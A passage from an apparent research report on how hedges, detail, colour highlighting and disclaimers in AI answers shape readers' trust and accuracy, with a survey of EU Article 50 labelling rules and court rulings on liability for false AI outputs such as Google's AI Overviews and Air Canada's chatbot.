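| Average move towards the AI's position (points) | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Judgements that moved away from the AI's position | 22.7% | 17.6% | 17.5% |

The last figure in the table is calculated from the paper's counts, because the percentage it prints doesn't match them.

Wu and colleagues call the plain tone "medium confidence" and suggest that a balanced tone persuades without provoking resistance. But the plain responses did not express moderate confidence. They had neither hedges nor emphasis, which is how the model wrote by default, so the most persuasive tone was the one readers get when a company changes nothing. It is less certain that the plain tone persuades more than an emphatic one, because the researchers compared each with the hedged tone and reported no direct test between the two.

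In Wu and colleagues' experiment, detailed responses moved people about 3.7 points further than brief ones, according to the statistical model, and made them more likely to change sides. The paper prints the same average for both, apparently by mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive. Wu and colleagues added sources, facts and statistics together, so we can't tell from their experiment which of them mattered.

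The AI was always right about the factual claims, though participants didn't know this. The share of correct judgements rose from 63% to 80% after people read its responses. Hedging therefore made people less likely to accept correct answers. The experiment could not measure the benefit of hedging a wrong answer. The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Because the AI was always right, this mostly removed people who resisted it, so the results may slightly overstate its influence.

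### Hedges on right and wrong answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested hedges in answers from an AI that was often wrong. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four right and four wrong. Everyone could also open links or search the internet. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge was no evidence that an answer was wrong.

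Participants who saw no hedges answered 63.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 72.8% for those who saw first-person hedges ("I") and 67.9% for those who saw impersonal ones ("there is"). Only the first-person hedges improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount over no hedges. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the results are weak evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

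The next table, calculated from an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues, shows how often people accepted the AI's answer. The gap in the last column measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
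| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

The random hedges probably helped people spot errors by leading them to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Even when an answer had no hedge, this group accepted fewer wrong answers than the group that saw no hedges at all, so seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with every answer.

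The benefit also depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If the same acceptance rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people in the impersonal group would judge about 89% of unhedged answers correctly but only 80% of hedged ones. In the first-person group, the figures would be 87% and 85%. Randomly hedging a mostly accurate system's answers could leave people worse informed, because they would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

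Hedges reduced the harm from an unreliable AI, but people who saw them still did no better than a group with no AI, which got 74.2% of the questions right. Almost everyone in that group searched the internet.

Hedging may also make people less willing to use an AI system. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system averaged 2.91 in the group that saw first-person hedges and 3.25 in the group that saw none. One participant called the AI "very non-committal" and felt unable to trust it. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to prefer the plain tone that Wu and colleagues found most persuasive.

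Not everyone took the hedges as a reason to check. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the AI used them, and 102 mentioned trouble answering the question, such as conflicting sources. But a few thought the AI was trying to seem human or avoid liability, or that its makers had programmed it not to give medical advice. Readers who think a company hedges to protect itself have less reason to treat a hedge as a sign that a particular answer is doubtful.

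### Matching hedges to the model's confidence

Useful hedges require an estimate of which answers are likely to be wrong. Language models have some of that information, but their ordinary explanations don't convey it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers.

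A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability the model gave to the letter of its chosen answer. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They then showed 301 Americans the answers and explanations, but not these probabilities, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct.

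The area under the curve measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The confidence of people who read the ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60.

People generally overestimate how accurate language models are, according to UC Irvine's announcement of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The size of the overestimate may not apply to everyday questions, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50 to 63% of the questions right, so participants who simply assumed that the AI did about as well as usual would have overestimated it.

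In a second experiment, the models' answers expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. As intended, people were more confident in answers that were worded more confidently. They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation.

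The extra text did not help people spot errors. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference. This is more worrying than Wu and colleagues' finding about detail, because their detailed responses contained extra evidence for true claims, whereas here readers found the explanations equally reassuring whether the answer was right or wrong. Both scores were slightly lower than those for ordinary explanations, perhaps because the expressions of confidence in this experiment were unrelated to how sure the model was.

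Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the confidence expressed in an explanation did match the model's confidence. They kept only the responses from people who happened to have seen an explanation expressing the same level of confidence (low, medium or high) as the model had. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

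This result is promising, but it comes from a simulation. Throughout the experiment, participants had seen hedges that didn't match the model's confidence. If the hedges were reliable, people might learn to trust them more, or might stop paying attention to them after finding a few confident errors. The researchers also told the models what to say and sorted the results, rather than training a model to write such hedges.

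Better-matched hedges also did not improve participants' own answers. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the multiple-choice questions, so learning that the AI's answer was doubtful did not give them a better one. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, which probably explains why even random hedges helped them. Hedges are most useful when the display also gives readers an easy way to check the answer.

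### How hedges disappear in rewriting

A hedge also has to reach the reader. Software may shorten a report for a search summary and again for a phone alert, and a phrase such as "early results suggest" is easy to cut.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested how repeated AI rewriting changes a text. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only that output, with the same instruction. They continued each chain for 100 rewrites and ran it 100 times.

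One text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, in which the researchers tracked 26 details. After 100 rewrites, the article had shrunk to about 50 words and kept an average of 8.8 of those details. Place names and sums of money often survived. Hedges were among the first details to disappear, with a half-life of one rewrite. Few texts are rewritten 100 times, but this suggests that one or two rewrites may be enough to remove a hedge.

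Ghafouri and Ferrara warn of "certainty inflation", in which a claim is repeated without its hedge. For example, a councilman in the article argued that the project's budget was likely to increase, and a later version might state the increase as a fact. Their evidence is thin because they tracked only two hedges, and the article's claims disappeared as fast as the hedges did. In many chains the doubtful claim and its hedge may have disappeared together, which would leave readers less informed but not falsely certain.

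When a claim is lost, readers can also lose a reason for doubt. A councilman had voted against a city project and called its timeline unrealistic. Only 1% of people who read the rewritten article could identify him, while 78% knew how much the city planned to spend.

A second test shows more clearly how rewriting changes a text's certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious called the sweeteners' benefits speculative, and the most emphatic called them a "biological certainty". The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10. After 100 rewrites, the cautious texts had become more assertive and the emphatic ones less so, and all of them scored close to 4.4.

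Rewriting makes texts sound about equally certain, however certain they were to begin with. A reader of the final versions could hardly tell which had started as speculation and which as a firm claim.

The researchers then recruited about 200 people, who read one cautious and one emphatic text, either in the original versions or after rewriting. They rated the texts from 1 to 7:

| | Cautious, original | Cautious, rewritten | Emphatic, original | Emphatic, rewritten |
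|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Appropriately confident | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would share | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

Readers found cautious text more credible and were more likely to share it after rewriting removed its hedges. But emphatic text gained even more credibility when rewritten, so the loss of hedges can't be the whole explanation. Readers may also have preferred more normal prose, since the original cautious text about sweeteners had a hedge in almost every phrase and the emphatic text called their benefits a mathematical fact. A better test would put the hedges back into the rewritten text and change nothing else.

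Despite the higher ratings, people were no more willing to use artificial sweeteners after reading the rewritten texts. They were slightly less willing after reading the cautious text, though that difference could be due to chance.

Ghafouri and Ferrara told the model to pass on what was important but did not mention uncertainty. A company that summarises medical or scientific text could tell its model to keep expressions of doubt, then check whether it does. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test this, and they used only one model.

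### Colour-coded confidence

Highlighting can point to the exact word or number that needs checking, which a hedge at the start of a long answer can't do. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested highlighting on a shopping task. Participants had to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, and could look up the measurements with a search tool.

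Their first experiment, in spring 2023, showed why people might need help. Some participants used ordinary web search, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. On four easy comparisons, both groups were about equally accurate, and the AI group was much faster. The fifth comparison involved a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of down. In the AI group, 47% chose the right car, compared with 93% of the web search group. Both groups rated their results as equally reliable, so the AI group seems not to have noticed the errors.

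In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool built on the older GPT-3, which let the researchers see the probability it gave to each number. One group saw plain answers. A second saw numbers in red if the model gave them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw only the red highlighting. Everyone did two easy comparisons and then a hard one, in which the first answer was likely to be wrong.

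On the hard comparison, 26% of people shown plain answers chose the right car, compared with 58% of those shown red and green highlighting and 53% of those shown red alone. Accuracy on the easy comparisons stayed high in all three groups. This is better evidence than the drop in trust that Li and Aral found for answers highlighted in orange, because it shows that people corrected errors without rejecting good answers.

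The coloured highlighting led people to check answers more often mainly when there was an error to find. Among those who asked for the whole comparison in one query, 2 of 19 people with plain answers made a useful second query on the second comparison, and 2 of 19 did so on the hard one. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so on the second comparison and 15 of 31 on the hard one.

However, the study's design made checking unusually useful. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard comparison. The red numbers therefore usually marked real errors, and asking the same tool again gave the right answer. In ordinary use, a model may be confident when it is wrong and may repeat the error when asked again.

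In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found that highlighting the uncertain parts of GPT-4o's answers had less effect on whether people relied on the AI than a standing disclaimer or hints that did not state the answer. Highlighting also gave people a worse impression of the advice. Each of the 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered first alone, then again after reading advice that might be right or wrong.

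This may be partly because of what the colours measured. A low probability can reflect uncertainty about a fact, or just that the sentence could be phrased in several ways. For example, a model might split the probability between "large" and "big" when there is no uncertainty about the size. When the next word is a car's length, the alternatives are mostly different lengths, so a low probability is a better sign of a possible error. It is a poorer guide to errors in the steps of a logical argument. Spatharioti and colleagues cite earlier research on computer code that is consistent with this. It found that highlighting the parts programmers were likely to change helped more than highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability.

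The two tasks also differed in whether people could look up more information after a warning. A car buyer who saw a red number could run another search. Someone estimating the number of beans in a photograph had nothing to look up, because Bo and colleagues had chosen tasks that people couldn't solve with a search engine.

### Standing disclaimers

A disclaimer is the easiest of these signals to add, since a company can put the same sentence beside every answer without estimating which ones are wrong. But if it makes people equally warier of right and wrong answers, and the system is usually right, the extra caution leads them to reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

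The three displays that Bo and colleagues tested reduced reliance on wrong advice, but mostly by reducing reliance on all advice, so people were generally no better at deciding when to follow it.

On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only one of the three displays to improve calibrated reliance. It also brought people's confidence closer to their performance when they relied on the advice. Neither benefit appeared when people estimated the contents of the jars.

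People can't tell from a disclaimer which answers are wrong, so any improvement has to come from what they do after reading it. This may explain the difference between the tasks. People who doubt advice on a logic question can reread the argument and find the flaw, but they can only guess again if they doubt an estimate of 600 beans. This explanation is untested, and the result, which comes from just two logic questions, may not apply to others.

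The experiment also gave the disclaimer favourable conditions. Participants had already worked out their own answer, and they could earn a bonus for being right. Bo and colleagues chose this design to imitate a student who tries a problem before consulting ChatGPT. But many people ask the chatbot first and so have no answer of their own to compare with its reply. Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance, but students, too, have a reason to check their work.

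Hints, which gave guidance without stating the AI's answer, helped more consistently than the disclaimer. They made people better at sticking with their own correct answers on both kinds of task, but people needed significantly more time. Someone who asks a search engine a simple question is also unlikely to want a hint.

None of the three displays made people reliably aware of their mistakes. In some cases, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. People who feel more confident after a mistake have little reason to check it, even with a disclaimer on the screen.

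These participants saw a disclaimer for only a few questions. Chatbot users see the same small notice every day and may stop reading it, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit on the logic questions would last with daily use. Paying attention to a warning isn't always enough either. Explicit warnings about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from shifting people's attitudes. There is little evidence so far that disclaimers help readers recognise a wrong answer.

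## What the law requires of those who display AI output

Two kinds of law affect how companies display AI output. Labelling rules, such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, require them to tell people that AI produced what they are reading. Liability rules, such as the law of defamation, determine who is legally responsible for a false statement. A company can follow the labelling rules and still be liable, and courts have disagreed about how much a link or a warning protects it.

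### Who owes what under Article 50

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets the article. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

Under EU law, an organisation's duties depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer of an AI system. A provider develops the system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for purely personal purposes.

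| Situation | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| A person interacts directly with an AI system | Provider | Tell the person that it is AI, unless this is obvious |
| A system generates or substantially alters text, images, audio or video | Provider | Add machine-readable marks and give people a way to detect them |
| An organisation uses AI to make a deep fake | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial |
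| An organisation publishes AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI wrote or altered it, unless a person reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

Another duty covers systems that recognise emotions or sort people by their physical traits. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, but the other duties were not delayed. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

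### Search summaries, phone alerts and autocomplete

A search company that shows its own AI summaries decides how to use the system, so it looks like a deployer. But if it also developed the system and runs it under its own name, it is a provider too. The Commission confirms that one company can hold both roles, and that large search engines may count as providers when they build AI into their services. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* reports that a Munich court also identified Google as a provider in a May 2026 ruling on its AI Overviews, although the court did not apply the AI Act.

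Providers and deployers have different duties, so the displays they produce differ. A provider must tell people that they are dealing with AI and add marks that software can read. A deployer must put a visible label on published text.

A search company probably has to tell users that AI wrote its search summaries, although the guidelines do not mention such summaries by name. The guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange, which can be as short as one prompt and one reply. They exclude AI search that retrieves information "without generating or modifying content", but a search summary is generated content.

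The search company probably does not also have to add the visible label. That duty covers only published text, meaning text that a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read. The Commission's example of unpublished text is a news summary written by a chatbot that only the user who asked for it can see. A search summary written for a single query is similar. If the company stored one summary and showed it to everyone who typed the same words, that would look more like publication.

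The next table applies these definitions to several displays. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from the Commission's definitions, not examples it gives.

| Display | Notice that the reader is dealing with AI | Visible label on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's news summary, seen only by the user who asked | Yes, unless obvious | No |
| AI summary on a search page | Probably | Probably not, if written for one user |
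| AI summary of news alerts on one person's phone | Probably not | Probably not |
| Autocomplete suggestion in a writing box | No | Probably not |
| Newspaper's unreviewed AI summary on its website | No | Yes |

Neither duty seems to apply to the phone alert. Its reader can't send the system any input, so there is no two-way exchange, and each summary appears on one person's phone. If this reading is right, Article 50 would not have required a visible label on Apple's false alerts under the BBC's name. The line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", which Apple later added, would be more than the article requires.

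The Commission lists autocomplete among the systems that do not interact directly with people. The duty to notify users therefore does not cover it, although autocomplete has shifted writers' attitudes in experiments. A notice might achieve little, since explicit warnings did not prevent the shift.

The requirement for machine-readable marks applies more widely, and the European Commission includes AI summaries of text among the outputs that need them. Readers can't see these marks, though. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary set of measures for complying with Article 50, also treats text under 200 tokens (words or parts of words) as often too short to carry a hidden watermark. A 100-word summary, the length that Xu and colleagues tested, would usually fall below that limit.

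### Published text and the exception for human review

Suppose a journalist writes an article about a town council's decision, and the newspaper's website displays an AI summary of the article. The newspaper must label the summary if nobody has reviewed it. The journalist's work on the article does not count as a review of the summary.

"Matters of public interest" include politics, public health, consumer safety, science and culture. The European Commission also gives the examples of a lifestyle site's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease, a listed company's report to investors, and a weather institute's storm warning on social media. The rule doesn't cover fantasy novels, or product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health or safety.

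A publisher can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must address the substance and at least include checking the facts. Correcting the grammar or having a second AI system check the first one's output is not enough. The publisher loses the exception if it uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

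Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The publisher must make it easy to find out who holds that responsibility and how to contact them.

This exception could make the label more informative. If publishers label only what the law requires, an AI label on a news article will mean that no responsible person checked it. Readers already assume something close to this, since Altay and Gilardi found that people took a bare "AI-generated" label to mean full automation. But publishers can also label reviewed text, and readers who don't know the rule can't tell which practice a website follows.

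The exception also gives publishers a reason to review AI text, because reviewed text can go without a label, and labels tend to make readers think the text is less accurate. Readers benefit if the review is real, but an authority may find it hard to tell whether it was. The code requires signatories without established editorial procedures to describe their staff and methods, but not to keep a record of each review. Media companies already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

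### Who does not have to label

Article 50 does not require a private person to label a deep fake they make for purely personal purposes, even if they post it on social media. People who regularly earn money from their posts count as professionals, so the exemption does not cover them.

A social network that only distributes other people's AI content is not a deployer of the system that made it. The Commission encourages such platforms to preserve labels and marks, but Article 50 does not oblige them to. The labelling duty may not have applied to some of the unlabelled deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, because a private person made them or because they were older than the rule.

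A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, also requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce certain risks to society, such as harm to elections. It lists prominent marking of realistic fakes as one way to do so, whether or not the fakes were made with AI.

### What counts as telling people

Article 50 requires companies to give people "clear and distinguishable" information about their use of AI no later than a person's first interaction with the system or first exposure to the content. The Commission says that a notice fails this test if people can easily miss it under normal conditions, such as one in terms of use that people often don't read. A notice hidden in layers of menus fails for the same reason.

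The Commission also rejects several kinds of visible notice. A general statement such as "Services on this website use AI" does not identify which output came from AI. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" is ambiguous, and "this system uses LLMs" describes the technology without making clear that users are dealing with a machine.

A website may, by contrast, give the editor's contact details in its terms and conditions. People who want to complain can look them up there, but readers need to know about the AI when they see the text.

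One prominent notice at the start of a conversation is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, services for children, and AI companions that people may become attached to. It also warns that too many notices can cause "banner blindness", where people stop seeing them.

The code gives more detail about design. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. On 8 July, the Commission judged it an adequate way to show compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that don't sign it must still comply with Article 50 and show that their own measures are adequate.

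A label that follows the code has the capital letters "AI" as its main element. Companies can use a free EU icon or design an equivalent. People must be able to notice the label without clicking anything or paying sustained attention. For published text, the suggested positions are above the text, near the headline, or with the publication details at the beginning. Wang and colleagues tested a label at the end of the article, which would be too late under these rules.

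Researchers tested icons with people in several EU countries before the Commission chose a design. Icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and easier to notice. The EU set therefore includes icons that read "AI generated" and "AI modified", as well as a plain "AI" icon. The code's summary of these tests does not cover whether any icon helped people judge if content was true.

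The word "modified" should help with the problem Altay and Gilardi identified, since readers can see from it that AI did not produce everything. But the same word could be used for both a journalist's article with one AI-written paragraph and an article that AI largely rewrote.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the code's two sections, according to the European Commission (2026). Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the section for providers, which covers machine-readable marks and detection. None of the five is among the 219 signatories of the section for deployers, which sets the rules for visible labels. Those signatories include advertising agencies, news sites, and companies such as Lufthansa and Iberdrola.

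### Labels about origin, not accuracy

Article 50 requires companies to disclose where content came from, not whether it is true. The opening recitals of the European Commission's code state that the label does not aim to inform people about "the trustworthiness of the content". An AI summary needs a label if nobody reviewed it, even if it is accurate, but not if an editor checked it and missed a mistake.

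The Commission nevertheless expects the rules to affect trust. According to its guidelines, telling people that they are talking to an AI is meant to help them avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust". Knowing that an AI wrote a text can help readers adjust how much they trust AI text in general, but it can't show them which claims are wrong.

A label also doesn't make illegal content legal. The Commission tells platforms to ignore the label when judging whether content is unlawful. Whether a company is liable for displaying a false and damaging statement therefore depends on other laws, and most of the important rulings so far concern those laws.

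### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two German publishing companies (case 26 O 869/26). In January, a search for one company's name and the German word for "scam" had produced an AI Overview that linked the company to fraud and subscription traps. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the company's name.

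The summary advised readers to be extremely cautious and not to pay unjustified demands, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's account of the case. It had confused the publishers with other businesses that really were dubious, and some of the connections it described appeared in none of the pages it cited.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used, so they resubmitted the complaint through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later summaries included a note that the publisher should not be confused with the dubious business.

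Google's main defence was that it had only displayed other people's information. German courts have long treated search engines as indirectly responsible for the pages they list, making them liable only if they fail to act after learning of an obvious violation. The court instead treated the summary as Google's own statement and held Google directly responsible.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the main reasons for the ruling. The AI summary used its own words and contained claims found in no source. Treating it like a list of search results would also have left the publishers without a remedy, because they could not sue the cited websites for claims those websites never made.

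The court added that earlier rulings had protected search engines because people need them to find their way around the internet, and that people don't need AI summaries in the same way. It also relied on Google's sole control of the system.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summary was a complete statement that readers could understand on its own, and that nothing in it suggested it was unreliable (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The heading identified the text as an AI overview, but the court did not accept that this made readers responsible for checking it.

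The court compared these users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, according to PPC Land (2026). A newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The evidence on citations supports the comparison, since few people check the links beside an answer.

The court objected that the summary gave no sign of being unreliable. This leaves open how it would have treated a clear warning beside the particular claim. Such a warning would be harder to provide than a general label, because Google's system would need to detect that the claim was doubtful.

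Google pointed out that the false summary no longer appeared, but this did not end the case because the court found that the system could generate something similar again. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. The court also rejected a small part of the publishers' request and made them pay 20% of the court costs.

The AI Act did not help either side. The court noted that people's right to complain to a supervisory authority under the Act is in addition to their rights under other laws. Article 50 had not yet taken effect, and nothing in the court's reasoning suggests that complying with it would have protected Google.

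The order was a preliminary injunction, and Google said in June that it would appeal.

### Other German rulings

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a more favourable view of AI Overviews in a trade mark case. A perfume company complained that the summaries mentioned its brands and directed users to cheaper imitations. The court ruled that Google had not used the brands in its own advertising because reasonably attentive users would see the summaries as a search format based on other websites.

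The links helped Google in the Berlin case. According to SKW Schwarz, the court emphasised that each statement linked to a matching search result and that the text stayed close to those results. In the Munich case, the text went beyond its sources. The courts also applied different laws, so the rulings don't necessarily conflict. Berlin was a trade mark case, where the question was whether a company had used a sign to promote its own business, while the Munich case concerned damage to a company's reputation.

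Together, the rulings suggest that links protect a company better when they support what the summary states. That could be a problem for AI search generally, since Oumi found that links often failed to support every detail of a correct answer. Most unsupported details don't damage anybody's reputation, but a company can't assume that links make its summary a mere report of what others have written.

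Other German courts have reached similar conclusions on different legal grounds. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court refused to act against an AI Overview about plastic surgery because it did not find the text false when read as a whole, but it accepted that Google could be liable for a false one. The same month, a Hamburg court applied the law on personal reputation to a claim a chatbot had made up. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on the law against unfair competition and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno expects that appeal to bring the wider question before the federal court.

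### When warnings helped the company

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, an American court gave much more weight to warnings. In 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. The answer included a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and the court ruled for the company in May 2025 without a trial.

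The court concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as a statement of fact. OpenAI's terms and the ChatGPT screen warned of errors, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link to the lawsuit. Riehl also soon established that the accusation was untrue, and he did not publish it.

American defamation law also generally requires the person suing to prove some degree of fault, such as carelessness. The court found none, partly because OpenAI had tried to reduce errors and had warned users about those that remained. Walters conceded that the answer had caused no actual loss.

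The ruling does not establish that a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes" protects a company from every claim. One of the warnings was about the specific task Riehl had set, and he had material to check the answer against. Someone reading a search summary about an unfamiliar business may have neither. The ruling also came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts.

Walters and the Munich publishers got different results partly because they sought different remedies. The publishers asked the court to stop Google from repeating the claims, and German law does not require proof of fault for such an order. Walters sought damages, and a company's efforts to prevent errors matter more when a court is deciding whether to award damages than when it is deciding whether to order the company to stop repeating a claim.

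PPC Land describes two later American suits, both filed against Google in 2025, that could test how far the reasoning extends. The solar company Wolf River Electric sued over a made-up claim that a state attorney general was suing it, and the activist Robby Starbuck sought $15 million over other false statements. Walters's case was weak on damages, but a company that can show it lost customers would not have that problem. A court might also expect ordinary search users to be less cautious than a journalist testing a chatbot.

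### A chatbot that speaks for its company

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned false information about the company's own service. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Its answer indicated that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused because it did not give the discount to passengers who had already travelled.

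The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the policy there, and that the airline was not liable for information from the chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments in February 2024. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

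Like the Munich court, the tribunal did not accept that a link to correct information excused a false answer. Its decision does not bind other courts, and it rested on a different legal basis, negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim usually requires a loss caused by relying on the false statement, and Moffatt had lost money by relying on the answer when buying the tickets. Someone who comes to believe a false statement about history or science has no comparable loss to claim. Courts can therefore correct displays that cost customers money or damage reputations, but they will rarely hear cases about the many other false answers that people believe.

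### Disclosure rules in the United States

In the United States, general consumer law already sets standards for notices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, requires many advertising disclosures to be "clear and conspicuous". The FTC defines this in its 2023 endorsement guides as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online disclosures should also be unavoidable. A notice in the terms of use would fail both this test and the EU's.

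Some states have rules specifically for AI. Since 2019, California has prohibited companies from passing off a bot as human to sell people something or influence their vote. A company avoids liability if it clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot. The law is narrower than Article 50, which requires notice whether or not the company intends to deceive anyone.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer users a visible label for that content. It does not cover text, so it would not require a label on a written search summary or chatbot answer.

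These state rules, too, concern the origin of content. The FTC's general standard goes further and covers any claim that misleads people, whoever or whatever wrote it. FTC staff said in their 2013 guidance on online advertising that a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't cure a false one. For example, a company that advertised a product with a false health claim written by AI could not rely on a small notice that AI can make mistakes.

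## Who is responsible for honesty when the display misleads

Most misleading answers never lead to a court case, but someone may still have acted unethically. It is often hard to tell whether anyone did, because several people shaped what the reader saw and each made only a small change.

In an invented example, a health website licenses a language model from the company that developed it. A reader asks whether a herbal extract prevents migraines, and the model correctly answers, "In one small trial, people who took the extract had fewer migraines, but the difference could be due to chance." The website's layout has room for only 60 characters, so its software shortens this to "People who took the extract had fewer migraines." Those words appear in large type at the top of the page, with a link to the trial report. Almost nobody opens the report, which includes the caveat about chance, so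 most readers conclude that the extract works.

| Step | Who was behind it | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a hedged sentence | The model's developer | That some customers shorten answers, but not what this website would do |
| Software removes the hedge | The website's engineers | What readers would lose, by comparing the two sentences |
| The rest goes at the top in large type | The website's designers | That every answer gets this treatment, however weak the evidence |
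| The page gets a link | The website's designers | How few people open it, from the site's own records |
| The reader believes the extract works | The reader | How weak the trial was, by opening the link |

Everyone in the table has an excuse. The developer's model wrote an accurate sentence, the engineers had to make it fit, the designers used their standard layout, and the reader trusted a true sentence on a health website. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which an organisation causes harm even though none of its members did anything that looks seriously wrong.

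Responsibility is clearer if we consider the website as a whole. Its staff had both versions of the sentence and the records of who opened the link. The reader could have discovered the problem only by opening the link, and nothing on the page gave them a reason to.

### True sentences that mislead

The philosopher of language Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how people communicate more than their words literally mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving enough relevant information. They use this assumption to work out implicatures, Grice's term for things a speaker communicates without stating them.

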